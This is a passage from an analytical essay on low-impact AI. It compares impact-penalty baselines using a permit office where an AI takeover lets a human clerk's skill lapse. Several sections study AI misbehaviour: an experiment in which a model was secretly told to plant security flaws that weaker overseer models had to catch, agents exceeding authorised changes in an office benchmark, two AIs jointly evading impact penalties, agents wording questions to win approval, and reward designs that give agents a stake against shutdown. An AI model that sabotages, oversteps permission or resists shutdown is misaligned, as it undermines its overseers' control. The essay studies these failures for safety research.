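| Months 3, 6 and 9 | 9 | 1 | Between 4/3 and 4 |
| Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 8 | 0 | Above 4 |

A designer who would accept four months of lapse can state that limit, and the best policy within it earns 10 points. But no weight reliably leads to this policy. As β passes 4/3, the agent switches from deciding all 12 months to deciding nine. This is a small version of the problem with the dial. It arises because each extra month the clerk works loses the agent one point and removes the same amount of penalty, until the last.

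A limit also helps the clerk because a larger task reward can't override it. But a limit of zero would rule out any task that requires some impact, such as making an omelette, and this drawback led researchers to prefer a penalty over a hard rule.

### Putting low impact first

A designer could also rank low impact above the task reward. The agent would find the policies with the lowest penalty, then choose the one with the most task reward among them. This is called lexicographic ranking, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties.

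Under either baseline, refusal and the rota both have a penalty of zero, while a full takeover does not. The agent would choose the rota because it earns 8 points and refusal earns none. It would not take over fully from the clerk however many points the director gave for a month of decisions or however long the assignment lasted, so the designer wouldn't have to choose a weight.

This depends on more than one policy having exactly zero penalty. If the measure records whether a person makes the decision, refusal is the only policy without a penalty, and the agent never starts. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, finishing the task always has a penalty, so an agent with this ranking would never finish. Lindner and colleagues point out that in environments sensitive to small disturbances, nearly every action changes something. The designer could tell the agent to ignore deviations below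 some threshold, but would probably choose a threshold at which the agent still does its job.

The ranking also puts avoiding the smallest loss ahead of the largest gain. An agent that would give up four months of permits to preserve the clerk's competence would do the same to preserve a rubber stamp, if the stamp was on the list. The ranking makes no difference when every policy has the same penalty. For example, after the director renews the assignment, the new baseline doesn't include the clerk's competence, so the agent can decide every application.

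### Letting recorded harm set the weight

All the methods so far set the weight before anyone knows what the agent will do in practice. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust it while the agent works and apply this method to agents built on language models.

At each step, a strong model proposes several actions and gives each a score for usefulness, U. One of them is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. Several weaker models, the overseers, then score every proposal. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between the score for that action and the score for the baseline action. This keeps the form of attainable utility but replaces the agent's ability to pursue other goals with any opinion that can be expressed as a number. The system carries out the action with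 the highest value of U − λΔ. Afterwards someone, or something, reports a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and the weight changes:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls a little after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up no higher than α, even if the situations the agent faces change or an adversary picks them. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes harm, so a large enough weight always makes the agent safe.

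The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of bug reports and feature requests. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, using few, more or many steps. About half the time, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The patch with the fewest steps was the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

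| Method | Problems where the chosen patch had a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target throughout, but with a 10% target the system solved only about half as many problems as it did without oversight. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate with a 5% target was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for an alternative method in which the overseers vote.

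The loss of reward was smaller in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. Without a penalty, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, the same as without a penalty within the margin of error. With a target of 5%, the reward fell to 39.5.

This reverses the usual procedure, because the weight depends on the harm people record rather than on whether the agent finishes the task. If someone recorded the clerk's lapse as harm, the weight could rise no matter how much the director wanted the permits. But in the software test, the researchers knew which patches were harmful because they had planted the flaws. In an office, someone has to report the harm, and the director, who asked for the takeover, may not.

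Suppose the controller in the permit office updates once a month, with the η of 0.3 from the software test and a target α of 10%. Suppose the overseers' scores differ by 0.25 in a month when the clerk would lapse and are equal in other months. This system compares actions one step at a time, so in month 3 it compares 1 − 0.25λ with 0 and leaves the month to the clerk if λ is at least 4. If λ starts at 5, the agent begins with the rota.

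The rota works and nobody reports any harm, so the weight λ falls by 0.03 a month. In month 33 it is 4.04, and the clerk gets the work. In month 36 it is 3.95, so the agent decides the applications and the clerk lapses, although nothing about the clerk's situation has changed in those three years.

Suppose the clerk then complains, and the controller receives a loss of 1. The weight rises by 0.27, and nine quiet months cancel the increase. One loss in 36 months is a rate of about 3%, well under the 10% target, so the system has done what its designer specified. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A skill that a person can lose only once poses a similar difficulty, though the loss is far smaller.

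If nobody ever complains, the weight λ keeps falling. In the software test the researchers stopped it at zero, but the general rule sets no lower limit. If λ became negative, the agent would gain by choosing actions that the overseers score very differently from the cautious action.

Overman and Bayati consider imperfect reports. Random errors average out over time, and delayed reports weaken the guarantee only temporarily. But errors that always go in the same direction can leave a permanent excess of harm as large as the error. If the director records every lapse as 0 and the clerk would have recorded it as 1, the error is as large as it can be, and the guarantee no longer rules out any level of harm.

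The baseline assumption that doing nothing is harmless also fails once the clerk can no longer pick up the work. From month 37, doing nothing leaves applicants without an answer. If applicants reported that as harm, the controller would raise the weight, which would push the agent towards doing nothing.

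## Rules that exempt the requested result from the penalty

A single weight covers both the permits and the clerk's competence, so a designer who lowers it to get the permits decided also reduces the penalty for letting the clerk's competence lapse. The designer can instead leave the weight alone and write a rule that exempts the wanted effect from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein favour this because designers can't list every bad effect in advance but usually know which good effect they want, and can exempt it specifically. The rules researchers have proposed differ in how much else they exempt.

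### The same decisions without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI incurs a penalty if the probabilities of their values depend on whether it is on. An AI that sends a useful message will probably fail this test, because a sensible message is itself strong evidence that the AI is running. One of their remedies is to compare only worlds that contain the same message:

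R = max over w of |P(V(w) | X, O) − P(V(w) | ¬X, O)|

Here V(w) stands for the values of all the variables in world w, X is the event that the AI is on, and O is the message. O has to be possible without the AI, so the design includes a second system that sends a random message whenever the AI is off. That system would very rarely send O.

In the permit office, O is the year's decisions. Whether the clerk lapses when the AI is off depends on who or what produces those decisions. If a random generator produces them, the clerk has no more to do than in the real office and lapses in the same month, so the penalty for the lapse is zero. If the clerk produces them, the clerk stays in practice, and the penalty is 2.5β, as with the inaction baseline.

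Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a human as a possible stand-in for the AI, along with an emulated brain, a chatbot or a less intelligent AI. They want a stand-in that could plausibly send a coherent message, so that receiving one is no longer a sign of the AI. They weren't trying to protect the stand-in's job, and a chatbot might serve their purpose as well as a person, but the choice between them matters a great deal to the clerk.

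A designer who is unsure which stand-in to use might include both. Suppose that when the AI is off, the office flips a coin each month to choose between the clerk and the generator. In a month with 20 applications, each either granted or refused, the generator has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 of the AI's decisions. A clerk who would agree with the AI on nine applications out of ten has about a 12% chance. So if the office makes the same 20 decisions with the AI off, the clerk almost certainly made them, and the lapse counts nearly in full. To keep the lapse from counting, the designer has to rule out the clerk as a possible author of the decisions.

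Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the rule also exempts everything in the message itself. If the AI wrongly refuses the bakery's permit, the comparison world contains the same refusal, so the penalty for it is zero. They see the method as a way to block every other route by which the AI might influence the world, so the message is the remaining danger.

Their other version compares worlds with the same success. Someone asks the AI for stock market advice and, if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, announces that the advice was good. The AI then has to keep its impact low compared with a world in which somebody else's lucky advice led to the same announcement. This is safe only if the announcement is not too unlikely without the AI. If the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random pick replaces its recommendation when it is off, that pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being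 the best. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes something that could have happened anyway more likely.

This works well for the clerk if the director's announcement is "the office met every deadline". Without the AI, that would most likely happen because the clerk decided the applications, so the penalty for the lapse is 2.5β. But the director asked for an AI to take over the job. If the announcement is "the AI ran the permits for a year", it can't happen without an AI, so there is no world to compare with. The designer would have to supply one, perhaps with another company's AI doing the job. The clerk lapses in that world too, so the penalty is zero.

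### Two AIs and a laser

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe how AIs that each count as low-impact can together produce a large effect. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to aim a laser at it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the planet is a very large impact, so they use two, Alice and Bob. Alice gives the x-coordinate and Bob gives the y-coordinate, and each one's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In the worlds Alice's objective counts, the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so a correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing and she can give it. The same applies to Bob. The laser hits the asteroid, and neither AI is penalized for it.

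The director could divide the permits in a similar way. One agent checks each application against the building rules, another checks it against the land-use plan, and the office issues a permit when it has both answers. Each agent assumes the other is off, in which case the clerk would still decide every application and stay in practice, so each agent's penalty is zero. But both agents are running, so the clerk has nothing left to decide and the lapse comes in month 3, as before.

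Readers of *high impact from low impact*, an early forum version of the idea, doubted that it adds anything. One argued that it would be simpler to ask for the x-coordinate and not mention the other AI. Another pointed out that if designers can make an AI act on a false belief despite the evidence, they don't need two AIs, and that if they can't, a capable AI will realize the belief is false. A third pointed out that an AI that assumes the asteroid will hit has no reason to avoid harm that would come afterwards. It might start a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computers, because it assumes the investors will die before they lose their money. The permit agents have a milder form of this fault. Each assumes that the clerk still looks at every application, so each would expect the clerk to catch its mistakes.

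The follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, describes a worse problem. Alice's penalty covers only the case in which Bob is off, so she could build a robot that gives the right coordinate in that case and does something quite different if he is on. Armstrong and Levinstein meet the same problem when they consider having the AIs work out a general concept of low impact under the false assumption and then apply it in the real world. The concept "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" would pass. They would like to exclude such artificial concepts but have no easy way to tell them from natural ones. The clerk's lapse is much less dramatic but has the same form, since the clerk loses a skill only if the other agent is on.

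The scheme would probably fail within a year in an office. Armstrong and Levinstein say it breaks down if the AIs can observe their surroundings, because an agent that must act as if the other were off, while seeing that it is on, will behave unpredictably. By the second month, either agent could see from the files that the office had issued permits without the clerk.

A director can get the same zero by accident, without deceiving any of the agents. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, describes two AIs with the same task, each of which takes over if the other fails. Each can reason that the other would do almost the same work without it, so its own impact is close to zero. If the director hires two permit agents so that one can cover for the other, then in each agent's inaction baseline its partner runs the office and the clerk has no work.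 Keeping a spare is ordinary good practice for important software, so this may be a more realistic way for the lapse to go uncounted than the laser scheme.

### A baseline that restarts with every reward

Vika's post on baselines offers another way to stop an agent from undoing its task. When the agent receives a task reward, the designer restarts the inaction baseline from the current state. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt and collected its points, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. She calls this a hybrid of the inaction and stepwise baselines, and adds that the designer still needs inaction rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects.

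The agent in the permit office earns a reward every month, so the baseline restarts every month. This makes it a stepwise baseline, the outcome if the agent paused for the current month only. The agent receives a single penalty of 0.25β for the lapse, in month 3.

How much of the lapse the rule excuses depends on how often the director rewards the agent, even though the clerk's year is the same in every case. Suppose the designer calculates each month's penalty before restarting the baseline. With one reward at the end of the year, the baseline never restarts in time to reduce the penalty, which is the full 2.5β. With a reward every six months, the penalty runs from month 3 to month 6 and totals β. With a reward every three months, it is 0.25β again.

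Vika makes the proposal only for sparse rewards, which come rarely, and it is reasonable for those. A monthly reward for ongoing work isn't sparse. But restarting the baseline after even a single reward for a finished job removes what little protection the clerk had. With the inaction baseline, an agent that had cleared a fixed pile of applications by month 8 could retrain the clerk, hand the work back and lower its penalty by β. If the baseline restarts in month 8, it includes the lapse, so doing this would no longer lower the penalty.

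### How the director words the request

The causal proposal by Lindner and colleagues exempts whatever follows from the goal in a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it causes. The simplest way to build this into a penalty would be to include the goal's consequences in the baseline, so that they no longer count as deviations.

The clerk's lapse follows from the goal only if the goal is for the agent to decide the applications. A director could describe the same year's work differently, which would move the lapse elsewhere in the diagram.

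Suppose the request is "get the applications decided". The goal state is a set of decided applications, and its consequences are that applicants start building and fees come in. The clerk's idleness and the resulting lapse in skill come from the agent's method, so the agent's penalty for a full takeover is 2.5β, and the agent is free to undo the lapse. Suppose instead that the request is "take over deciding the applications". Now the goal is that the agent does the deciding, which leaves the clerk idle and causes the lapse. Because both follow from the goal, the penalty is zero, and the rule bars the agent from undoing the lapse.

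| The director's request | How the lapse relates to the goal | Penalty for the lapse after a full takeover |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the applications decided" | It follows from the agent's method | 2.5β |
| "Get the applications decided within two days" | It follows from the agent's method | 2.5β |
| "Take over deciding the applications" | It follows from the goal | 0 |
| "Take over deciding, and keep the clerk able to step in" | It is a failure to reach the goal | The agent loses task reward instead |

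If the director only wants the applications decided and rewards the agent whenever they are, the agent earns 12 points by doing nothing, because the clerk decides them. A full takeover earns less, 12 − 2.5β. To get any work out of the agent, the director has to ask for something the clerk doesn't already provide, such as speed. If the clerk needs two weeks per application and the director wants answers in two days, the agent has a reason to act, and the lapse is penalized. If the director wants the clerk to stop doing the work, perhaps to save the salary, the honest wording is "take over", which exempts the lapse from the penalty.

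Most requests aren't this precise. A director might well write "please take care of the permits this year", and an engineer would have to turn that into a goal state. Whether the penalty counts the lapse would then depend on which node in a diagram the engineer chose, and the engineer might choose it without thinking about the clerk. Lindner and colleagues also leave the method unfinished for tasks in which the agent collects reward along the way, as the permit agent does, because such tasks have no single goal state to start from.

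Arbital objects that a rule exempting the further effects of a completed task "seems to allow too much". Its example is an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink. People will notice their pink cars, which is fine. But the AI could use pink paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves, and any copying after the cars are pink would also be an effect of the completed task, so the rule would exempt it too. To allow the noticing but not the copying, the designer would need a list of good and bad effects, which designers adopted the penalty to avoid.

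Arbital considers, without endorsing, a distinction that doesn't depend on values, between effects that follow from most ways of doing a task and effects that follow from only a few. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice, and only a few lead to runaway machines. This distinction would exempt the loss of the clerk's role from the penalty, because nearly every way for an AI to decide all the applications leaves the clerk idle, and an agent has to make a special effort to avoid that. Arbital is also wary of this test, because people who ask an AI to shut down a nuclear plant want it to try hard to prevent a leak, not to release the amount of radioactivity that is typical for a shutdown.

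Arbital's list of effects that a good impact measure should rate as small includes the fall in hospitals' income after an AI cures cancer. Some of that income pays people for work that the cure would make unnecessary. Hardly anyone would withhold the cure to protect those jobs, but the example still treats a loss of work as an allowed effect.

### Lists of what the agent may change

A designer can let the agent change only what someone has said it may, instead of exempting whatever follows from the goal. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a set of features, such as the state of a carpet or the position of a box. The agent knows that some features are free to change and others are locked, and it treats any it is unsure about as locked until the user says otherwise. In their example, a robot has to turn off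 a switch across a room. The request implies that the robot may change its own position and the switch, but it doesn't settle whether the robot may dirty the carpet on the way.

The permit agent would start with permission to change the status of the applications and also who decides them, since the director asked for that. The clerk's competence is a separate feature that the director never mentioned, so it stays locked. The agent therefore adopts the rota from the start, with the clerk deciding every third month. Because the lock is a prohibition, no task reward can outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that permission to change one feature gives no information about any other. This protects the clerk, because the director can agree to the clerk stopping work without having agreed to the clerk forgetting how to do it.

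The robot can ask about unknown features, but Zhang and colleagues limit how many it may ask about so that it doesn't wear the user out. It first discards features that it would have no reason to change whatever the answers were. From the rest it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. Suppose the permit agent may ask one question. Permission to let the clerk's competence lapse would raise its reward from 8 points to 12, and permission to throw away the paper forms would save some time, worth 1 point. It could miss 4 points by asking about the forms but only 1 by asking about the clerk, so it asks about the clerk. It chooses that question because the clerk's competence stands in the way of the most reward, not because losing it would matter most to anyone. In simulations with ten randomly placed carpets,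 the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it scaled much better with the number of features per question.

The director might refuse to accept eight months of work as the finished task. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, require the robot to reach its goal. It keeps asking the user questions until it has a permitted plan or can prove that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. In one of their examples, two routes to the switch share a feature that the user may have locked. A robot that asks about the shared feature first needs 1.7 questions on average, because a single "no" rules out both routes. One that starts with the feature most likely to be free needs 2.24.

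In the permit office, every plan that covers all 12 months lets the clerk's competence lapse unless the clerk takes courses. Because the plans share this effect, a sensible agent would ask the director early whether it is acceptable. If the director says yes, the agent takes over completely with no penalty. If not, it reports that it can't do the job as requested. Either way, the director has to consider the clerk's competence before the clerk loses it, which none of the other rules ensures.

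The method has several gaps. The agent asks only the user, not the clerk. The features must already be in the agent's description of the world, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has such a description in terms that people understand. The 2018 paper also allows "revertible" features, such as a door that the robot may open if it closes it before the end. If the director made the clerk's competence revertible, the agent could let it lapse in month 3 and arrange a course that finishes in month 12. The clerk would be competent at the end of the year, but that competence would lapse again within three months if the director renewed the assignment.

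An agent that gets more reward when the answer is yes also has a reason to phrase its question to get a yes. Arbital raises this problem for any procedure in which programmers approve consequences, since the AI shouldn't want them to approve things by mistake. A busy director would probably answer "May I handle all the applications?" differently from "May the clerk lose the ability to decide them?", although both request the same permission.

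An agent could use impact penalties to choose its questions. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, particularly when the penalty conflicts with a positive task reward. Arbital similarly suggests showing operators a plan's effects in order of size, so that they don't miss a large one. With the stepwise baseline, the agent would raise the clerk's lapse once, in month 3, the last point when the answer could still help. If the description of the office left out the clerk's competence, the agent would never raise the lapse.

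Current AI agents built on language models work with informal versions of such lists. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how well agents keep to such limits in 201 small office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has conditions for success and a separate list of the changes the user has authorised. If an agent is asked to cancel one meeting and cancels the whole series, it meets the conditions for success but also makes changes the user has not authorised.

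Eleven models from several companies each tried every task once. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%, with individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the description. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of these runs. The tasks are short and artificial, and newer models have since overtaken several of those tested, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between finishing a task and staying within one's permission.

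The benchmark would not detect the clerk's lapse. It checks the agent's successful tool calls for unauthorised changes, without measuring how much harm they do. The permit agent's tool calls are all decisions on applications, and the director authorised every one, so the agent would have a perfect record after a year.

### What the principal expected the agent to do

A designer could also measure impact against what the principal expected the agent to do, instead of against an inactive agent. This suits cases in which doing nothing would be strange. People expect other drivers to keep driving, so by this standard a car that stays in its lane has no impact, and one that drifts across the road has a lot.

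In the comments on Vika's post, one reader asked whether an impact measure should judge the baseline, since what happens by default can be terrible. Vika replied that the baseline is there to filter out changes the agent didn't cause, and that specifying what ought to happen usually takes human input for each new environment. Turner asked how anyone would know what ought to happen. Part of that difficulty goes away when a principal asks an agent to take over a role, because the principal has said what the agent should do.

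The director expected the agent to decide applications every month, and in a forecast of that year the clerk's competence lapses in month 3. The real office matches the forecast, so the penalty is zero. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent incurs a penalty for using the rota to protect the clerk's competence. The clerk is then competent from month 3 to month 12 while the clerk in the baseline is not, which adds up to 2.5β. But this baseline contains a working permit office all year, so if the agent wrongly refuses the bakery's permit in month 5, the refusal counts, whereas the stepwise baseline misses it.

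The result is different if the designer uses the outcome the director expected instead of the behaviour. A director who didn't consider the clerk's need for practice may have expected the AI to decide every application and the clerk to be able to step in at any time. Measured against that outcome, the penalty for the lapse is 2.5β. But no policy in the worked example can produce that outcome, so the agent would be penalised for failing to do something impossible. The director's expectations contradict each other, and the penalty depends on which one the designer keeps.

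*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats an agent's actions as risks to price, uses a related reference point. It compares each intended action with a "safe default", fixed in advance, which is the least committing action that still serves the same intent. If the intent is to get this month's applications decided, the default might be to draft decisions for the clerk to check and sign, which would keep the clerk somewhat in practice. If the intent is for the AI to decide them, the default might be an AI decision that applicants can appeal, and the clerk would be idle under both the default and the intended action. The wording of the intent therefore matters much as it does for the causal rule.

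### From the least to the most excused

The table ranks the rules for the request that the director actually made, which was for the AI to take over the job.

| Rule | Penalty for the lapse after a full takeover | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted changes | The agent may not let the clerk lapse | Permission from the director removes the prohibition |
| Comparison with the same output | 2.5β, if the clerk is the stand-in | With a random generator or another AI as the stand-in, 0 |
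| Baseline that restarts with every reward | 0.25β | With a single reward at the end of the year, 2.5β |
| Exemption for whatever follows from the goal | 0 | If the director asks only for decided applications, 2.5β |
| Expected behaviour as the baseline | 0 | If the director expects the agent to keep the clerk in practice, 2.5β |
| Two agents that each assume the other is off | 0 | Nothing that the director asks for or expects |

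The expected-behaviour baseline exempts more than the causal rule because it depends on what the director expects rather than on the wording of the request. If a director asks for decisions within two days and assumes the AI will make all of them, the causal rule penalises the lapse but the baseline exempts it.

The two agents excuse the lapse however the director words the request. Even if the director told them to keep the clerk able to step in, each would assume that the other was off and that the clerk was still deciding every application, so neither would see anything it needed to do.

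## Baselines that would count a requested takeover, and what they cost

A designer who wanted the clerk's lapse to keep counting could change the baseline, the task reward, or how the penalty is used once the agent has calculated it. Krakovna proposed rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, and Lindner and colleagues suggested treating a high penalty as a reason to ask the designer. Two other options, a baseline with a fixed date and a baseline that contains a practised human, are extrapolations from published ideas and have not been tested in experiments.

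### A baseline with a date

A dated baseline is the office as it was before the director first gave work to an AI. Every later assignment uses the same date, so a renewal no longer removes the lapse from the penalty. Over 24 months of full takeover, the penalty is 5.5β whether the director asks once, twice or every month.

The closest published idea is the "baseline value" in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which is how well things would go if nobody deployed an agent, measured from the moment it becomes available. The paper gives the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, so its comparison, like Armstrong and Levinstein's, would count the lost competence of a clerk whom the director moved to the archive on the day the AI arrived. But each agent's baseline starts when that agent becomes available. If another company's AI takes over in month 13, its baseline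 begins in month 13, when the office has no competent clerk. To protect the clerk, the baseline for a job has to keep the same start date when the agent changes.

Even if the total is right, the agent may not act on it. An agent with a 12-month assignment plans for 12 months and ignores any penalty that falls on the next assignment. The table shows what happens at a weight of 3 if each assignment's agent plans only to the end of that assignment.

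| How the director divides 24 months | Month in which the clerk lapses | Penalty over the two years |
|---|---|---|
| One assignment of 24 months | 24 | 0.25β |
| Two of 12 months | 12 | 3.25β |
| Four of 6 months | 6 | 4.75β |
| Eight of 3 months, or 24 of 1 month | 3 | 5.5β |

When assignments are short, the penalty is large, but most of it comes after the one decision it could have changed. The clerk stays competent throughout only if β is above 4, the weight at which the agent adopts the rota. The designer could make each agent plan past its own term, but such an agent also has a reason to care whether the director renews its term.

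The dated baseline gives the agent a reason to repair the damage. Suppose that a course in month 13 would restore the clerk's competence and lose the agent 1 point. If the clerk then decides in months 16, 19 and 22 to stay in practice, the agent earns 8 points in the second year with no penalty. If the agent leaves the clerk out of practice, it earns 12 − 3β, so it arranges the course whenever β is above 4/3. If the baseline restarted in month 13, the agent would gain nothing from the course.

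The same feature penalizes the agent for things it didn't do. The second company's AI incurs 3β in its first year for a lapse that the first company's AI caused. If the dated baseline is a snapshot of the first day and the clerk retires in month 6, an agent that never decides an application incurs 4.75β over two years, compared with 1.75β if the snapshot is renewed after the first year. The first-day snapshot also gives the agent a longer-lasting reason to interfere, for example by losing the retirement forms.

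The dated baseline would fail the formal test for interference in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, for a reason unrelated to retirement. Without the task reward, doing nothing scores −3β for the second company's AI, while arranging a free course in month 13 and then doing nothing scores 0. Under the test, retraining the clerk is interference because it departs from the default course of events for a purpose other than the task. A designer who wants the agent to repair an earlier agent's damage has to accept a baseline that fails the test.

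A forecast from the fixed date, instead of a snapshot, would allow for the retirement. But the forecast has to cover more years each time the director renews. Suppose clerks in these offices have a 20% chance of leaving in any year. This clerk would then have about a 33% chance of still being there after five years, so the expected penalty falls from 0.25β a month to about 0.08β. This average is wrong for each clerk, who would either have stayed or left. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent not to stop the person on those occasions and not to break the vase itself on the others, so it has to be compared with what would have happened that time. A simulation can replay events with the same random numbers, but they don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulation, and nobody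 can replay five years of a permit office without the AI.

The expected penalty shrinks only if the list names the clerk. An office without an AI would have hired a successor, so an entry such as "someone on the staff can decide applications alone" would keep its full penalty of 0.25β. The designer has to choose whether to count the clerk's loss or the office's, and only the clerk's becomes harder to establish every year.

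The baseline date also has to come before the AI is running. In the comments on Vika's post, a reader proposed comparing the agent's options with the current state. Turner liked the idea but replied that it gave the agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown, because the agent is on in the current state and being switched off would count as a large loss of ability. A dated snapshot of an office with a running AI would have the same fault if the measure covered what the agent can achieve, but the permit office's list covers only what the office can do.

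### A baseline with a practised human in it

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a sensible default when they suggested comparing a car on a winding road with one that follows the road. For a job that a person used to do, the sensible default might be a practised person doing it. At each step, the designer would compare the real office with one in which a fully practised clerk had decided that month's applications.

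The designer assumes this clerk is competent instead of predicting the clerk's competence from the present office. This distinguishes the idea from a stepwise version of Kosoy's agent that always defers to a human, which fails once the clerk is no longer competent.

If every comparison includes a practised clerk, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.25β a month from month 3 onward, which comes to 2.5β in the first year and 3β in the second. The designer doesn't need a date or a record of how the office reached its present state. The rest of the comparison can branch off from the previous month, as in the stepwise baseline. If the agent wrongly refuses the bakery's permit in month 5, the refusal counts, because a practised clerk would have granted it. It counts only once, because the comparison for month 6 starts from an office where the permit has already been refused. Permits that the agent rightly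 grants add nothing to the penalty, even if the measure counts gains, because the clerk would have granted them too. For an agent that takes over a moving car, the comparison would be a driver who keeps driving, so spilled coffee would count as well.

Within one 12-month assignment, the agent behaves as it does under the inaction baseline. At weights above 4, it keeps the clerk in practice all year, and it refuses the job only if the measure records who does the work.

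The practised-human baseline and the two forms of the dated baseline differ mainly in offices where something other than the agent has changed the staff. The figures cover two years.

| What happens in the office | Dated snapshot | Dated forecast | Practised human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides every month | 5.5β | 5.5β | 5.5β |
| The agent decides every month; the clerk was due to retire in month 6 | 5.5β | 0.75β | 5.5β |
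| The agent never acts; the clerk retires in month 6 | 4.75β | 0 | 4.75β |
| The agent decides every month in an office that never had a clerk | 0 | 0 | 6β |

The agent incurs the largest penalty in the table in the last case, although nobody has lost anything. A town that opens its first permit office with an AI would have a weaker AI, or a reason to hire and train a clerk it never planned to employ. Some people might want that because they think a town should always have someone who can decide permits, but the designer would then be setting the town's staffing policy without its agreement.

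The designer also has to describe the human performer anew for every task. For a clerk, that means settling how fast the clerk works, which rules they know and what they would decide in each case. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately keep the baseline in their 2020 paper independent of the task, which isn't possible with a practised human, and they leave the choice of default outside the paper's scope.

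Suppose the clerk and the AI agree on nine applications in ten. In a month with 20 applications, they differ on about two. If the AI correctly refuses an unsafe building that the clerk would have allowed, the penalty counts the refusal as a loss, so the AI would score better if it copied the clerk's mistakes.

The description could come from the office's own files. Turner's idea of training a "dumber" agent as the default could use the clerk's past decisions, and he thought of the main agent as improving on that default. The files would show what the clerk decided, which would be enough to predict decisions at least until the building rules changed. But a program trained on them needs no clerk, so the designer would still have to specify by hand that the clerk stays competent. Some work has no files because no person has done it. For example, nobody has read every permit in a country overnight,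 so an AI with that task has no human to be compared with.

### Rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done

Krakovna proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. She argues, in her post and in an appendix to the 2020 paper, that a designer can't put everything the agent should *not* do into the task reward, but can reasonably be expected to specify what it *should* do, including which effects belong to the task. In the conveyor belt example, the agent would get a point for every step at which the vase is intact, so it would lose points by putting the vase back on the belt.

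This works only up to a certain weight β. If the rescued vase adds d to the deviation at each step, the agent leaves the vase alone as long as βd is less than 1. If d is 0.25, the agent would put the vase back at any weight above 4, despite the new reward.

When a task has an end, the proposal can give the clerk the job back while the director keeps the result. Suppose the agent has to clear a fixed pile of applications, finishes in month 8, and then earns a point for each month that the pile stays cleared. Retraining the clerk and handing back the role doesn't bring the pile back. If the retraining course doesn't reduce the agent's points, handing back the role only lowers its penalty, from 2.5β to 1.5β, so the agent does it at any positive weight.

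The director in the worked example asked for an AI that runs the permits for a year, which is one of the tasks without an end point that Lindner and colleagues raise against the proposal. In such a job, "the task stays done" can only mean that the AI is still doing it. The agent then earns its reward for the displacement, as it already does in the example, so the proposal changes nothing.

The worry that a reward large enough to stop the agent from returning the job would also make it ignore harm is justified in the office example. Suppose the agent earns R points for each month it does the job. Once the clerk has lapsed, if the agent can only keep the job or hand it back to a retrained clerk, keeping it for a month is worth R − 0.25β and handing it back is worth 0. The agent therefore keeps the job if R is above 0.25β. An agent that has kept the clerk in practice faces the same payoffs in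 month 12, when making the decisions itself is worth R − 0.25β and leaving them to the clerk is worth 0. So any R large enough to stop the agent from returning the job also leads it to let the clerk lapse by month 12.

The fixed pile shows how serious the objection about shutdown can be. With a single reward for clearing the pile, the agent loses nothing if the director switches it off at the start of month 9. With a point for every month the pile stays cleared, it loses 4 points. The same 4 points that help the clerk also weaken the director's control over the agent. Careful agents are affected too. In the standing job, an agent that follows the rota and has no penalty would lose 4 points if the director switched it off at the start of month 7.

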